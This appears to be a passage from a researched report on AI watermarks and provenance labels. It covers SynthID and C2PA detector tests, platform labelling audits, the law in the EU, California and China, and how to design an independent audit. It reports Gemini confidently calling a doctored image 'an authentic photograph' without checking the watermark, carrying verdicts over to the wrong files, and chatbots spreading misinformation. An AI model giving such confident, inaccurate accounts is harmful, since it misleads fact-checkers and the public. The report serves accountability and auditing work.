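They left out Anthropic because it does not generate photorealistic images or videos.

Seven of the 13 companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Indicator called this a "seeming contravention" of the law, and the hedge is reasonable. The EU gave older systems until December, and only the 82 companies that had already signed the provider section of the Code of Practice had agreed to build a detector. California's duty already applied, but a company could dispute an outside estimate of its traffic. Companies lost that defence on 30 September, when California removed the traffic threshold.

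Only one of the six companies with a detector had a tool that identified every image from its own generator. The results of the 243 tests are behind a paywall, and Indicator's free summary doesn't name the successful detector or the seven companies without a detector. Google could be among the seven, because in August only selected testers could use its dedicated detector and everyone else had to ask Gemini.

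Even a good detector can easily fall short of a perfect score. If the 243 tests had been spread evenly over six detectors, each would have faced about 40. A detector that finds each marked image 95% of the time would catch all 40 with a probability of 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. At 99%, the probability is about 67%. The five imperfect scores could therefore come from fairly good detectors or nearly useless ones. A detector may also have missed an image because the company failed to mark it.

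### One White House image, three answers

In January 2026 the White House's account on X posted an image of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted an image of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes how its reporters used Gemini to look for SynthID in the White House image, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version. Gemini answered that, based on SynthID, Google's AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the first two, and that Noem's appeared to be the original.

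The Intercept published a story on that basis. A few hours later a Google spokesperson told the reporters that the company could not reproduce the result, so they tried again. The second answer called the White House image "an authentic photograph" and did not mention SynthID, although the reporters had named it in their question. It also described Levy Armstrong as stoic, which fits Noem's picture, not the one they had asked about. The third answer, less than an hour later, did cite SynthID, but now the result was that Google's AI had not made the image, though another company's AI might have.

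The second answer was wrong, because the White House did not dispute that someone had doctored the image. But they could have used any company's tool, so the doctoring does not show whether the first or the third answer was right. Gemini either reported a watermark that was not there or later missed a real one. Outsiders had no other easy way to look for the mark. Google repeatedly asked for the exact wording of the reporters' first question, which they had not kept. They gave Google the files and a description of the question so that it could search its logs, but Google never explained the discrepancy.

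### A fault that anyone could reproduce

The fact-checking site Lead Stories ran a better controlled test in July 2026, after Gemini had given conflicting verdicts on one video in different chats. Schenk writes in *Warning* that he made a picture of a robot with Gemini, used a phone to photograph a person, and prepared a short video of each. He then opened four separate chats, uploaded two files to each, and asked after each upload whether the file had a SynthID watermark.

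| Chat | First file | Second file | Verdict on the second file | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Real photo | AI image | No watermark | Missed mark |
| 2 | AI image | Real photo | Watermark | False alarm |
| 3 | AI video | Real video | Watermark | False alarm |
| 4 | Real video | AI video | No watermark | Missed mark |

In every chat, Gemini repeated its verdict on the first file for later files, even when they were of different types. For example, it reported a marked video as unmarked after an unmarked image. Several of Schenk's colleagues reproduced the fault with other files. Each time, Gemini displayed a message that it was connecting to a verification tool, so Schenk suspected that the mix-up happened after it had called the detector. On 16 July Google told Lead Stories that it had released a fix worldwide, and the site's retest appeared to confirm this.

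Because of this fault, error rates measured through Gemini would not have reflected SynthID's accuracy. A tester who uploaded 100 marked images and then 100 unmarked ones in one chat would have recorded a detection rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 100%. If the tester had uploaded the unmarked images first, both rates would have been zero.

A similar fault might also explain The Intercept's third answer, if that chat began with Noem's photograph. But nobody appears to have confirmed this, or shown that the fault already existed in January.

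Schenk's test was more useful than The Intercept's because he knew where each file came from. He also published the files and the steps, so Google could reproduce the problem. The Intercept started with an image of unknown origin, so repeating the question could not have shown which answer was correct.

### Five politicians' images

When Google opened its dedicated detector to the public on 7 October, Simons (2026) wrote in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that a SynthID watermark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file. Two weeks later Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, which the people who posted them denied. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

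The images may have been real photographs that someone had lightly edited with AI. Google adds SynthID to some edits as well as to images it generates from scratch. According to a report carried by techyes, Google extended the watermark to photographs altered with "reimagine", a feature of Magic Editor in Google Photos that changes part of a picture to match a written description. A photograph with a sky replaced this way would carry a real watermark, and the verdict "made or edited" would be correct. If a member of staff had made the edit, the politician could in good faith deny using AI. However, Google warned that some of these edits may be too small for SynthID to label, so this explanation is more plausible for a replaced sky than for a removed blemish.

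Chance false alarms are a less likely explanation. Google's published robustness tests used a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, at which a tester would expect five false alarms in about 5,000 genuine images. If Full Fact had checked 300 genuine images, the probability of five or more false alarms would be about 1 in 60,000, assuming independent errors.

The detector's false positives may not be independent, because a particular phone's image processing, or a format that one platform uses, could trigger it repeatedly. Google's update would fit such a systematic fault, but also a change to the threshold or to the wording of the verdict. The denials don't settle the matter either, because a politician has a reason to deny posting an AI-made picture. The original camera files would be better evidence, since a tester could run them through the detector and compare them with the posted versions.

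### The McConnell hoax

Google's SynthID watermark worked well in a case from July 2026. US Senator Mitch McConnell had gone into hospital on 14 June and had rarely appeared in public since. An image that seemed to show him in a hospital bed spread on Reddit and X. On 8 July the fact-checking site Snopes found the watermark in the image and concluded that it was AI-generated, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The watermark had survived screenshots and reposting across platforms, as The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026) reports.

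It was probably not the first such case. In January, The Intercept had mentioned a fake photograph of the arrest of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that SynthID had helped expose.

The McConnell image shows that a SynthID watermark can survive real-world resharing, but not how often it does. If the watermark had failed, Snopes would have found nothing and had no story about SynthID to publish. Published successes are therefore weak evidence of the detection rate. Snopes also ran its check eight days before Google announced a fix for the fault that Lead Stories found. If Snopes used Gemini, the result was reliable only if the image was the first file in the chat.

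### Where a wrong verdict can start

A wrong verdict can come from the watermark, the software around the detector, or the wording of the answer. The source matters to an auditor because only errors from the watermark count against a developer's claim that its watermark is robust.

In a July analysis, Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping, according to a survey of detectors by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026). Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that its watermark should survive common edits, but that heavy cropping can destroy the signal. The EBU also saw Google's detector miss a photo of an AI-generated image displayed on a screen.

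In a test for eWeek, OpenAI's verification tool recognised an original ChatGPT image but not a screenshot of it. The tool looks for both C2PA metadata and the SynthID watermark. It may have recognised the original from its C2PA manifest alone, which a screenshot would remove. If so, the watermark was missing or too weak to read after the screenshot, although OpenAI promotes it as the mark that can survive one. The test covered only one image, but testing a file before and after removing its metadata is a useful way to check whether the watermark can be detected by itself.

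Errors can come from the software around a detector. At Lead Stories, a working detector may have produced correct results that Gemini then attached to the wrong files. In The Intercept's second test, Gemini seems to have answered without using the detector. Google has said that Gemini also uses its own reasoning, which is a poor substitute for a detector. In August, Full Fact (2026) found that several chatbots gave its staff misinformation about fake content circulating online, even after the charity had published articles about that content.

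A dedicated detector avoids some of these problems because it shows users the result directly instead of through a chatbot. File size limits can still prevent a check. The EBU reports that Meta's tool accepts videos only up to 50 megabytes, and TikTok's accepts images only up to 20 megabytes.

On the day Google opened its detector to everyone, Novak (2026, *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*) tested Gemini on a picture he had made with Google's own AI. It showed Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, the purple McDonald's character. According to Gemini's answer, Grimace had been added to a real photograph of the two men. The answer was right that AI was involved but wrong about how much of the picture was real, and it could have led a reader to believe that the two men had posed together.

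Google's own wording varies in the same way. GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026) reproduces a launch picture in which the verdict is "This media was made with Google AI." Google's announcement, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026), describes the tool as showing whether Google AI or partners' tools "created" the content. Full Fact's five images came back as "made or edited", and the first answer The Intercept received referred to "all or part" of an image. A politician's retouched portrait and a wholly invented scene could both contain the same kind of mark, so "made" is too strong for the portrait and "edited" may be too weak for the scene.

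Simons reports that the dedicated detector can highlight which parts of an image or video carry the watermark. This could help separate the two cases, but not if an editing tool regenerates the whole picture to change one corner, because the mark might then cover everything.

According to Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, Gemini can also read Content Credentials, metadata that records the history of both AI and non-AI content. A photograph from a camera that signs its files can have valid credentials, so finding credentials is not evidence of AI unless they record its use.

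### Why one SynthID detector can miss another's marks

SynthID is a family of watermarks, and a detector may not read all of them. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) reports that a SynthID mark showed that a fake picture of the UK home secretary came from OpenAI's tools. According to Simons, Gemini would not have found that mark, because it reads only Google's. OpenAI's website reads only OpenAI's. In the eWeek test in July, Gemini missed a ChatGPT image and OpenAI's tool missed images from Gemini.

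| Detector | Whose marks it reads | What it checks | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector (synthid.com) | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow | Images, video, audio | Public since 7 October 2026, with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account |
| Gemini app | Google | Images, video, audio | Signed-in users |
| OpenAI's verification tool | OpenAI | Still images, audio | Public |
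| Meta's detector | Meta | Images, video, audio | Public |
| TikTok's detector | ByteDance products, including TikTok and CapCut | Images, video | Public preview |

The details for OpenAI, Meta and TikTok come from the EBU's survey of summer 2026, and the companies may have changed their tools since.

Detectors can be incompatible for technical reasons. A detector with the wrong key gets essentially random results, as it would from an unmarked photograph, so two companies could use the same method and be unable to read each other's marks because their keys differ. SynthID-O, the version for partners, is separate from the one in Google's own products, so a detector for one may not respond to the other.

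A company may also choose to report only its own marks. Since synthid.com reads marks from four companies, SynthID allows a single service to cover all four. Google has not said publicly whether Gemini's narrower coverage is due to keys, versions or policy.

Google announced the portal in May 2025 in *SynthID Detector*, along with a partnership with the verification company GetReal Security, so that others could detect the watermark. Most people had no access to the portal for more than a year. Testers still need an account with one of three technology companies, and a Google representative told Simons that there is no other way to log in.

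Meta and TikTok are outside this arrangement. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, and TikTok's tool looks for invisible watermarks and C2PA metadata from ByteDance products. The September inspection of ten AI tools could not read a watermark in Meta's image because its four checks did not include Meta's detector. A journalist with an image of unknown origin has to try several websites, and each additional detector adds a chance of a false alarm. Four independent detectors that each wrongly flag one genuine image in 1,000 would together flag about four in 1,000.

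### What a negative result can show

A negative result does not show that a file is genuine. The usual explanations are that the mark was damaged or that the generator adds none, but the file may also have been made before the generator began adding marks. The EBU notes that OpenAI's detector cannot recognise images that OpenAI's models made before the company adopted SynthID. The software may also have returned the result for another file.

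A calculation shows how little a negative result may change. Let p be the share of AI-made images among those a fact-checker receives, c the share of these whose marks the detector can read at all, and d the share of those marks that it finds after editing and resharing. If there are no false alarms, the chance that an unflagged image is AI-made is

p(1 − cd) / [p(1 − cd) + (1 − p)]

Suppose half of the images a fact-checker sees are AI-made, 30% of those carry a mark that the detector covers, and the detector finds 90% of the marks it covers. The chance that an unflagged image is AI-made is then about 42%, down from 50% before the check. Finding every covered mark would only lower it to 41%, but raising coverage to 90% while still missing 10% of the marks would lower it to 16%. With these numbers, the fact-checker would gain far more from wider coverage than from a more sensitive detector.

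The share of fakes that carry a watermark is unknown and probably varies a great deal. Most of the fakes in one hoax might come from a popular app that adds a watermark, while someone planning a serious deception could choose an open model that does not. A fact-checker who sees mostly careless fakes learns more when a detector finds no watermark than one who faces a deliberate forger.

Detectors that do not depend on watermarks could fill part of this gap. Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector, released as a public demo, looks for statistical traces that AI generators often leave in video and estimates the probability that each frame, and the whole clip, is synthetic. It is meant to work on videos from many generators, including those that add no mark. The EBU had mixed results with the demo. Such a tool may help someone decide whether a video is synthetic, but it cannot test a provenance claim,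 because it would flag an AI-made clip whether or not the developer had marked it.

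## Posting marked files on social platforms

Most people who come across an AI-generated picture see it in a social media feed and never run a detector. They only learn that AI made it if the platform recognises it and shows a label. Researchers can test this with a posting experiment, in which they upload files whose marks they have already checked and record what happens.

The tester generates an image or video with a known product and checks which marks the file carries. The tester then posts the file at the platform's default settings without declaring that AI made it, because a user's declaration can produce a label by itself. After a fixed wait, such as 24 hours, the tester looks for a label where a viewer would see it, then downloads the posted copy and checks its marks again.

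Whether a platform labels a post and whether the downloaded file keeps its provenance data are separate results. A platform can read a manifest when the file arrives, show a label, and then drop the manifest when it writes its own copy. People who see that post learn that AI made the content, but anyone who downloads the copy and posts it elsewhere passes on a file without the signed manifest. A platform can also leave an invisible watermark intact and show no label.

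If a posted file has no label, the platform is usually at fault, and the developer may still have marked the file as promised. Checking a copy downloaded from the platform is a better test of the developer's claims, because it shows whether the mark survives ordinary handling.

### One Sora video on eight platforms

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a small test from October 2025. Reporters made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that its Content Credentials named OpenAI as the issuer and described the clip as made with generative AI. They posted it on eight platforms at default settings. All eight stripped the Content Credentials, and only YouTube disclosed anything. Its disclosure was the phrase "Altered or synthetic content", with no mention of AI, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

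One clip cannot show how often a platform labels marked files. It is better evidence that the platform strips the marks, because a platform normally processes all uploads of the same type in the same way.

TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI-generated video, so they broke that promise when they left the test video unlabeled. Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, and Snapchat had no apparent connection to the standard. X had left C2PA after Elon Musk bought the company.

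The Post also reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials. A tester who used that version and skipped the first check would have blamed the platforms for missing a mark that the file never had. OpenAI seems to have since fixed this, because a Sora 2 video that researchers made in its developer Playground in September 2026 had a manifest.

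### Indicator's two audits

Indicator published a much larger test the same month. Over three weeks it made 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%.

Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. Another company's file format could not explain this, because each company controlled both the generator and the platform. TikTok labelled only the AI-generated videos made with its in-app tool.

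For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator posted its files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Whether a file got a label depended on the tool that made it, the platform and the device used for the upload. The device may matter because some phones and apps convert a picture before sending it, which could remove the metadata.

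Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share in March than in October. TikTok improved most clearly. In October it labelled nothing from outside its own tool, and the March files all came from other companies, so it must have started to recognise at least some outside content in between.

The size of the other changes is harder to interpret. Pinterest's rise from 55% to 67% could reflect better software at Pinterest, better marking by the AI developers, or a different mix of files. Google, for example, was adding C2PA metadata more consistently by March. The mix matters because a platform may always label one developer's files and never label another's. The October total also counts posts while the March total counts files, and a tester can post one file on several platforms.

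### Three generators, five platforms

IPTC used the March results to work out which marks each platform reads. OpenAI and Google both use a signed C2PA manifest to state that AI made a file, but they use different versions of the specification, and Google's is more complex. Meta AI puts the same statement in the unsigned IPTC source field.

| Generator and mark | Instagram | LinkedIn | Pinterest | TikTok | YouTube |
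|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, C2PA manifest | No label | Labelled | Labelled | Unclear | Labelled |
| Google, more complex C2PA manifest | No label | Labelled | No label | Unclear | Probably some |
| Meta AI, IPTC source field | Some labelled | No label | Labelled | No label | No label |

Instagram seemed to read the IPTC field but not C2PA, while LinkedIn seemed to read C2PA but not the IPTC field. Pinterest read both but could not interpret Google's version of the manifest. TikTok labelled none of Meta's files, so its one-third score must have come from Google's and OpenAI's files. The free summaries do not give the split between the two.

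The grid explains the two best scores, 67% for both LinkedIn and Pinterest, almost exactly. If each generator supplied a third of the files, a platform that always recognised marks from two generators and never from the third would score 67%. LinkedIn's software therefore probably worked consistently but could not read Meta's mark. With the same software, LinkedIn would have scored 50% if half the files had come from Meta, and 100% if none had.

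It explains Instagram's result less well. If the 105 images were split evenly, 35 would be Meta's. Even if all 15 labels went to those, Instagram would have missed more than half of the images whose mark it could read. The upload device may be one cause.

An outsider cannot tell from a missing label whether a platform can read the mark. Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity work at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

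IPTC, which maintains the source field and so has an interest in its use, recommends that AI developers use both marks. The March results support this advice. If OpenAI had also filled in the field, its images would have carried a mark that Instagram could read, as well as the one that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube already recognised. But the field is easy to forge, so someone could trick a platform that relies on it into labelling a real photograph as AI-generated.

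### Fifty-nine uploads in September 2026

There is one known posting experiment from after the EU and California marking duties took effect. On 21 September, Rijsbosch and colleagues used an empty account with standard settings to post the 17 files from ten AI tools whose marks they had inspected. They posted all 17 on Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos also on YouTube. A day later, 36 of the 59 uploads (61%) had a label: 14 of 17 on Instagram, 10 of 17 on TikTok, 7 of 17 on X and 5 of 8 on YouTube.

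Sorting the uploads by the kind of mark in each file shows which marks the platforms acted on:

| Machine-readable mark in the file | Files | Uploads | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA manifest | 11 | 38 | 28 (74%) |
| IPTC source field without a manifest | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Chinese AI-content tag | 3 | 11 | 4 (36%) |
| None | 2 | 7 | 2 (29%) |

Some of the files with a manifest also had SynthID, so the manifest may not have caused every label in that row.

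In the last row, Luma's two files had no machine-readable mark, yet YouTube labelled the video and Instagram labelled the image. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026, and that system may have recognised the video from its appearance. A label therefore no longer proves that the platform found a developer's mark.

The March grid was out of date by September. Instagram labelled one image in seven in March, but in September it labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI. If the March rate still applied and the files were independent, the chance of it labelling all five would be about 1 in 17,000. Instagram either began to read C2PA manifests or found another way to recognise the files.

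The four platforms also labelled all six files from their owners' tools: Gemini's video on YouTube, Meta AI's image on Instagram, two CapCut files on TikTok and two Grok files on X. In October 2025, Google and Meta had often failed to label such files.

Platforms were less reliable at recognizing files marked by other companies. TikTok's published policy is to detect AI content from C2PA metadata. The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that in July the company announced its seat on C2PA's steering committee and an expansion of its AI detection. Ten weeks later, TikTok missed both OpenAI files, Runway's image and Adobe's image, although the Content Credentials Verify tool could read the manifests in all four.

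X labelled files from Google, OpenAI and Runway but none from Adobe or CapCut, although those files also had manifests. X may accept manifests only from certain signers, but it does not publish its detection method. These results may have changed since September, because in November X was testing a wider automated system for tagging AI posts (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*).

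Some of the labels were hard to find. In the published results, six of Instagram's 14 labels and one of YouTube's five have a different symbol from the rest. The symbol probably means that the notice was in the post's description, since Instagram and YouTube are the only platforms that put some notices only there. If so, a viewer scrolling past would have seen eight labels on Instagram.

Each tool supplied at most one image and one video, so a single odd file could change a tool's result. All the uploads came from one new account over a short period, which may also have affected how the platforms treated them.

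Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded the posts where they could. Most of the original marks were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's verification tools could read. The remaining marks were presumably SynthID watermarks, because both tools look for SynthID and the platforms had removed most of the manifests. The sample is small, since at most four of the 17 files carried SynthID, but the result is independent evidence that the watermark can survive a platform's processing.

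TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote a new signal into the file when it applied a label, in both the ordinary metadata and a C2PA manifest. If someone downloads a labelled video from TikTok and posts it elsewhere, the next platform therefore has a signal to read. Downloads from YouTube sometimes had C2PA data, and the other platforms mostly added nothing.

### Counting labels on other people's posts

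Another method is to search a platform for AI-generated posts and count how many have labels. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that audits platforms, did this in 2025 and found labels on about half of the posts with AI imagery on TikTok and 23% of those on Instagram. Rijsbosch and colleagues had human annotators review 500 posts collected in August 2026. They identified 43 deepfakes in searches on topics such as war, elections and migration, and 14 of these (33%) had a platform label.

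These numbers are a better measure of what users see than a posting experiment, because they include files that people have edited, screenshotted or made with tools that don't mark their output. For the same reason, they are weak evidence about developers' claims, since nobody knows whether the 29 unlabelled deepfakes ever carried a mark.

The total also depends on what annotators can spot. Five posts with an AI label had looked genuine or doubtful to them, and the most convincing fakes may have neither a label nor a visible flaw. A tester who made the files avoids this problem because they already know the files are AI-generated.

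### Why the metadata disappears

A platform rarely shows viewers the exact file that someone uploaded. It makes smaller copies for different screens and connection speeds, which load faster and cost less to store. These copies lose the original file's metadata unless the platform's engineers have arranged to keep it.

Privacy is another reason to delete metadata. *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (2026), from the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that a photograph's metadata can include when and precisely where someone took it. Deleting everything protects users who do not know the information is there, and it is simpler than deciding field by field. But a field showing that Sora generated a clip does not reveal who used Sora to make it, so a platform could keep that field and delete the personal ones.

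A platform can easily keep an IPTC source field by copying it. Keeping a C2PA manifest takes more work, because the old manifest's hash no longer matches after compression and the platform has to sign a new manifest for its own copy. The standard allows the new manifest to include the old one as part of the file's history. TikTok's labelled downloads show that a large platform can add a new manifest, though that manifest records only TikTok's own label.

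The companies have explained little of this in public. Google told The Washington Post that Content Credentials were one part of its strategy and that "adoption will take time". LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record, and the other companies did not reply. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok told Indicator on background that labelling was a work in progress, and they did not dispute its findings. Neither outlet quotes a company giving file size or privacy as its reason for stripping.

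### What the law requires of platforms

The EU has no firm rule against platforms stripping marks from posted files. Its Code of Practice is for providers and deployers of AI systems. According to *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect* (Santos and Castellanos, 2026), the code's final text commits providers to make best efforts to preserve metadata marks and forbids removing them, but only encourages more detailed provenance information. Google and Meta signed as providers and also run platforms, and it is unclear whether the commitment still applies when someone posts a Gemini image on YouTube or a Meta AI image on Instagram.

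Another law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections. The act lists labelling deceptive synthetic media as one possible measure but does not require it. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines go further and recommend that labelled content keep its label when users share it on the same platform, as *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) explains. This recommendation does not cover a manifest in a file that someone downloads from one platform and posts on another.

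The AI Act also exempts people who make deepfakes for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duty to disclose them. Santos and Castellanos argue that this shifts the burden onto platforms. If the creator does not have to label a video, viewers depend on the developer's mark and on the platform to act on it.

California will impose direct duties from 1 January 2027. A 2025 law, AB 853, created them, and AB 2713, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, rewrote them before they took effect. They apply to social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and stand-alone search engines with more than two million monthly users. Under the text of AB 2713 published by CalMatters (2026), a platform must:

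- detect provenance data in the content it distributes;
- show users clearly whether the data identifies the content as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI, or recorded by a device such as a camera, and name the system or device;
- let users inspect the data on the platform, through a link or as a download.

It also may not "knowingly strip" provenance data or a digital signature from the content, to the extent technically feasible. AB 853 applied this ban to content that users upload and that the platform distributes. AB 2713 extended it to downloads, which are the copies an outside tester can examine. It also changed the download option so that a platform can offer the provenance data without the image or video. The committee traces AB 2713 to copyright owners' worries that AB 853 would help piracy.

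A platform accused of stripping provenance data could still argue that it did not do it knowingly or that keeping the data was not feasible. Published tests weaken the first argument, and TikTok's practice weakens the second. A larger gap is that the duties cover only provenance data that complies with or is interoperable with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. C2PA manifests should qualify, and the IPTC field probably does. SynthID is one company's technology, so a platform may have no duty to look for it, even though it was the mark that survived in September. The law does not require platforms to keep or display personal information, which answers the privacy objection.

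China has required platforms to label AI-generated content since 1 September 2025, when its labelling measures and a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI Generated Content* describes the platforms' duty as detecting and reinforcing AI labels. Platforms must add a conspicuous notice if a file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, if the user declares that it is, or if they suspect so from visible labels or other traces. In each case, they must also add their own name or code and a reference number for the content to the metadata, according to an English translation of the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*. A file downloaded from a platform that follows this rule therefore has more provenance information than when it was uploaded.

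The Chinese tags work less well abroad. In the September experiment, platforms labelled only 4 of 11 uploads of the three files with these tags, which came from Kling and HappyHorse, and X labelled none. No independent posting experiment on platforms inside China is known.

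## How to design an audit that does not rely on the developer

An outside auditor can combine the methods described so far and avoid the mistakes that weakened some published tests. The auditor should first write down what counts as marked and how many failures are acceptable, because a tester who picks the passing threshold after seeing the results can usually find one that gives the desired outcome. For signed metadata, "marked" could mean that a file has any manifest, or that its signer is on C2PA's trust list.

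Nemecek and colleagues sort the disputed claims about text watermarks by what it would take to settle them. Outsiders can settle some with public tools, others need the developer's cooperation, and a few need audit bodies that do not exist yet. They also warn that evidence about a published watermarking method is not evidence about the version a company has deployed. An audit should therefore test the products that people use and turn to the developer only for claims those tests cannot settle.

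### Listing the routes and keeping the files

A route is one way to get a file out of a developer's system. Suppose a company offers images and video through its website, a phone app, a paid API and one partner's app, and customers can generate new content or edit their own files in each. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 routes. Subscription tiers, file formats and older models still on sale add more.

The tester's location can also matter. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) note in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, a position paper they have since updated, that OpenAI's text watermark operates only in the EU or for customers who opt in. A tester in Paris and one in New York could therefore get different results from the same product.

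When testing image editors, the auditor should request edits that clearly change what a picture shows, such as adding a person. Santos and Castellanos explain that the European Commission's guidelines exempt minor alterations such as cropping and reframing. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* also requires signatories to keep the metadata marks on files that customers upload for editing, as far as this is technically feasible. The auditor can test this by putting one company's signed image through another company's editor and checking whether the earlier record is still in the output.

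The auditor should buy access through ordinary accounts, ideally several opened by different people. A developer that knew which account belonged to the auditor could mark that account's files more carefully than everyone else's.

As soon as a file arrives, the auditor saves the original, computes its hash, and records the route, account, device, location, prompt, settings and time. The auditor runs all tests on copies. If the auditor publishes the list of hashes before contacting the company, anyone with the files can later check that they were not altered in response to the company's reply.

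The hashes do not prove that the files came from the product, or that the auditor's download method kept the metadata. To check the source, a second person can repeat the failed requests from another account. To check the download method, the auditor can show that marked files from a similar route kept their metadata under the same procedure. The newer Seedance clips served as such a control in TokenRhythm's test of video models.

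### How many files are enough?

If a share p of a route's files carries the mark, the chance that all n files in a random sample are marked is pⁿ. The lower bound with 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

If the true share were any lower, a perfect sample would occur less than 5% of the time. Likewise, if a detector flags none of n genuine photographs, its false-positive rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence.

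| Files tested, with no failures | Share marked is at least | False-positive rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 78% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |
| 299 | 99% | 1% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

With two images per system, as in much of the Maastricht study, finding both marked supports only the claim that the system marks at least 22% of its images. A small sample is much better at exposing a gap in marking, because one unmarked file is enough to show it.

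The bound applies only to the kind of output that the auditor sampled. An auditor can learn little from a hundred portraits about nearly uniform pictures, which are hard to watermark invisibly, or from a hundred essays about computer code. The prompts should therefore include the hard cases. Files that come from one account on one afternoon may also all fail or all pass for the same reason, so it is better to spread the requests over several weeks. Products also change, as Kling 3.0 Pro did between TokenRhythm's two purchases.

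### Why one large pool can miss a gap

When developers fail to mark content, they tend to miss a whole access route, as ByteDance apparently did with Seedance 1.5 Pro. An auditor who sampled 299 files from a company's website and found them all marked could claim with 95% confidence that at least 99% of the website's files are marked, but could claim nothing about the phone app.

Drawing the 299 files from all routes in proportion to their use is better but can still fail. If one route never marks its files and produces 0.5% of the company's output, the sample has about a 22% chance (0.995²⁹⁹) of missing it. Taking five files from each of the 16 routes requires only 80 files and is certain to find it.

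A sample of five files per route also has a 97% chance of detecting a route that marks only half of its output, but only a 23% chance of detecting one that misses one file in twenty. A sensible plan is to take five files from every route first, then 59 from each route that passed and matters to the audit's conclusion.

Collecting 59 files from each of the 16 routes would produce 944 files. TokenRhythm paid about 49 cents per video clip, so the files might cost around $460 at that price. The audit would also require app subscriptions and many hours of clicking.

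Each of the 16 bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 56%. An auditor who wants 95% confidence that all 16 bounds hold needs to test 113 files per route.

### A blinded test of the detector

For the second part of the audit, the auditor needs files whose origin is certain. A workable set would be 100 marked files from the company's products, 300 real photographs and 100 files from other AI companies.

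The photographs should come straight from cameras that the auditor controls, because a picture from the web may already contain AI edits. They should also come from many different phones. If one phone's image processing sets off the detector every time, testing 300 photographs from another phone will not reveal it.

The files from other companies show whether the detector wrongly attributes content to this company. They should not come from companies that use the same watermark, because a SynthID detector that responds to an OpenAI image, for example, is probably detecting a real watermark.

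One person then shuffles the files, gives them neutral numbers and keeps the answer key. A second person uploads them without seeing the key and records each verdict word for word. Every file goes into a fresh session, since Gemini once carried its verdict on one file over to the next. Submitting some files twice, on different days, shows whether the detector's verdicts are consistent.

Auditors should submit each marked file to the detector twice, once as downloaded and once with its metadata removed, to show whether the detector can find the watermark without the metadata.

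If the detector finds 90 of the 100 marked files, its true detection rate is probably between 82% and 95%. If it flags none of the 300 photographs, its false-positive rate is at most about 1%. That bound is too high to check the rate of one in 1,000 that Google used in its published tests of SynthID. To support that rate, the auditor would need 2,995 photographs with no false positives, and a detector whose false-positive rate is exactly one in 1,000 would fail this test 95% of the time.

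Checking a false-positive rate of one in a million takes about three million photographs, which is too many to upload one at a time to a website. Luan and colleagues could run their text detector on a million unmarked texts because they had the software. It flagged six, while its nominal rate of one in 100,000 predicted ten. Auditors therefore have a strong practical reason to want a copy of the detector.

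### Adding ordinary handling

The auditor can now compress, crop, resize and screenshot copies of the same files and run the test again. Because the files are the same, any drop in the detection rate must come from the edit. The auditor should also edit and retest the photographs, because edits can cause false alarms too. The report should include the exact settings, such as the compression quality or how much of the picture was left after cropping, and a separate detection rate for each edit. An average over all the edits would mostly reflect which edits the auditor chose.

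Auditors can use the EU Code's list of ordinary processing that a signatory's marks should survive as a checklist. The list includes recompression, screenshots, mirroring and rotation, printing and scanning, and filming a screen. It also includes changes of pitch and speed for audio, and paraphrasing, repeated translation and swapping letters for lookalikes for text. The detector should also work after local changes, such as blurring a face for privacy.

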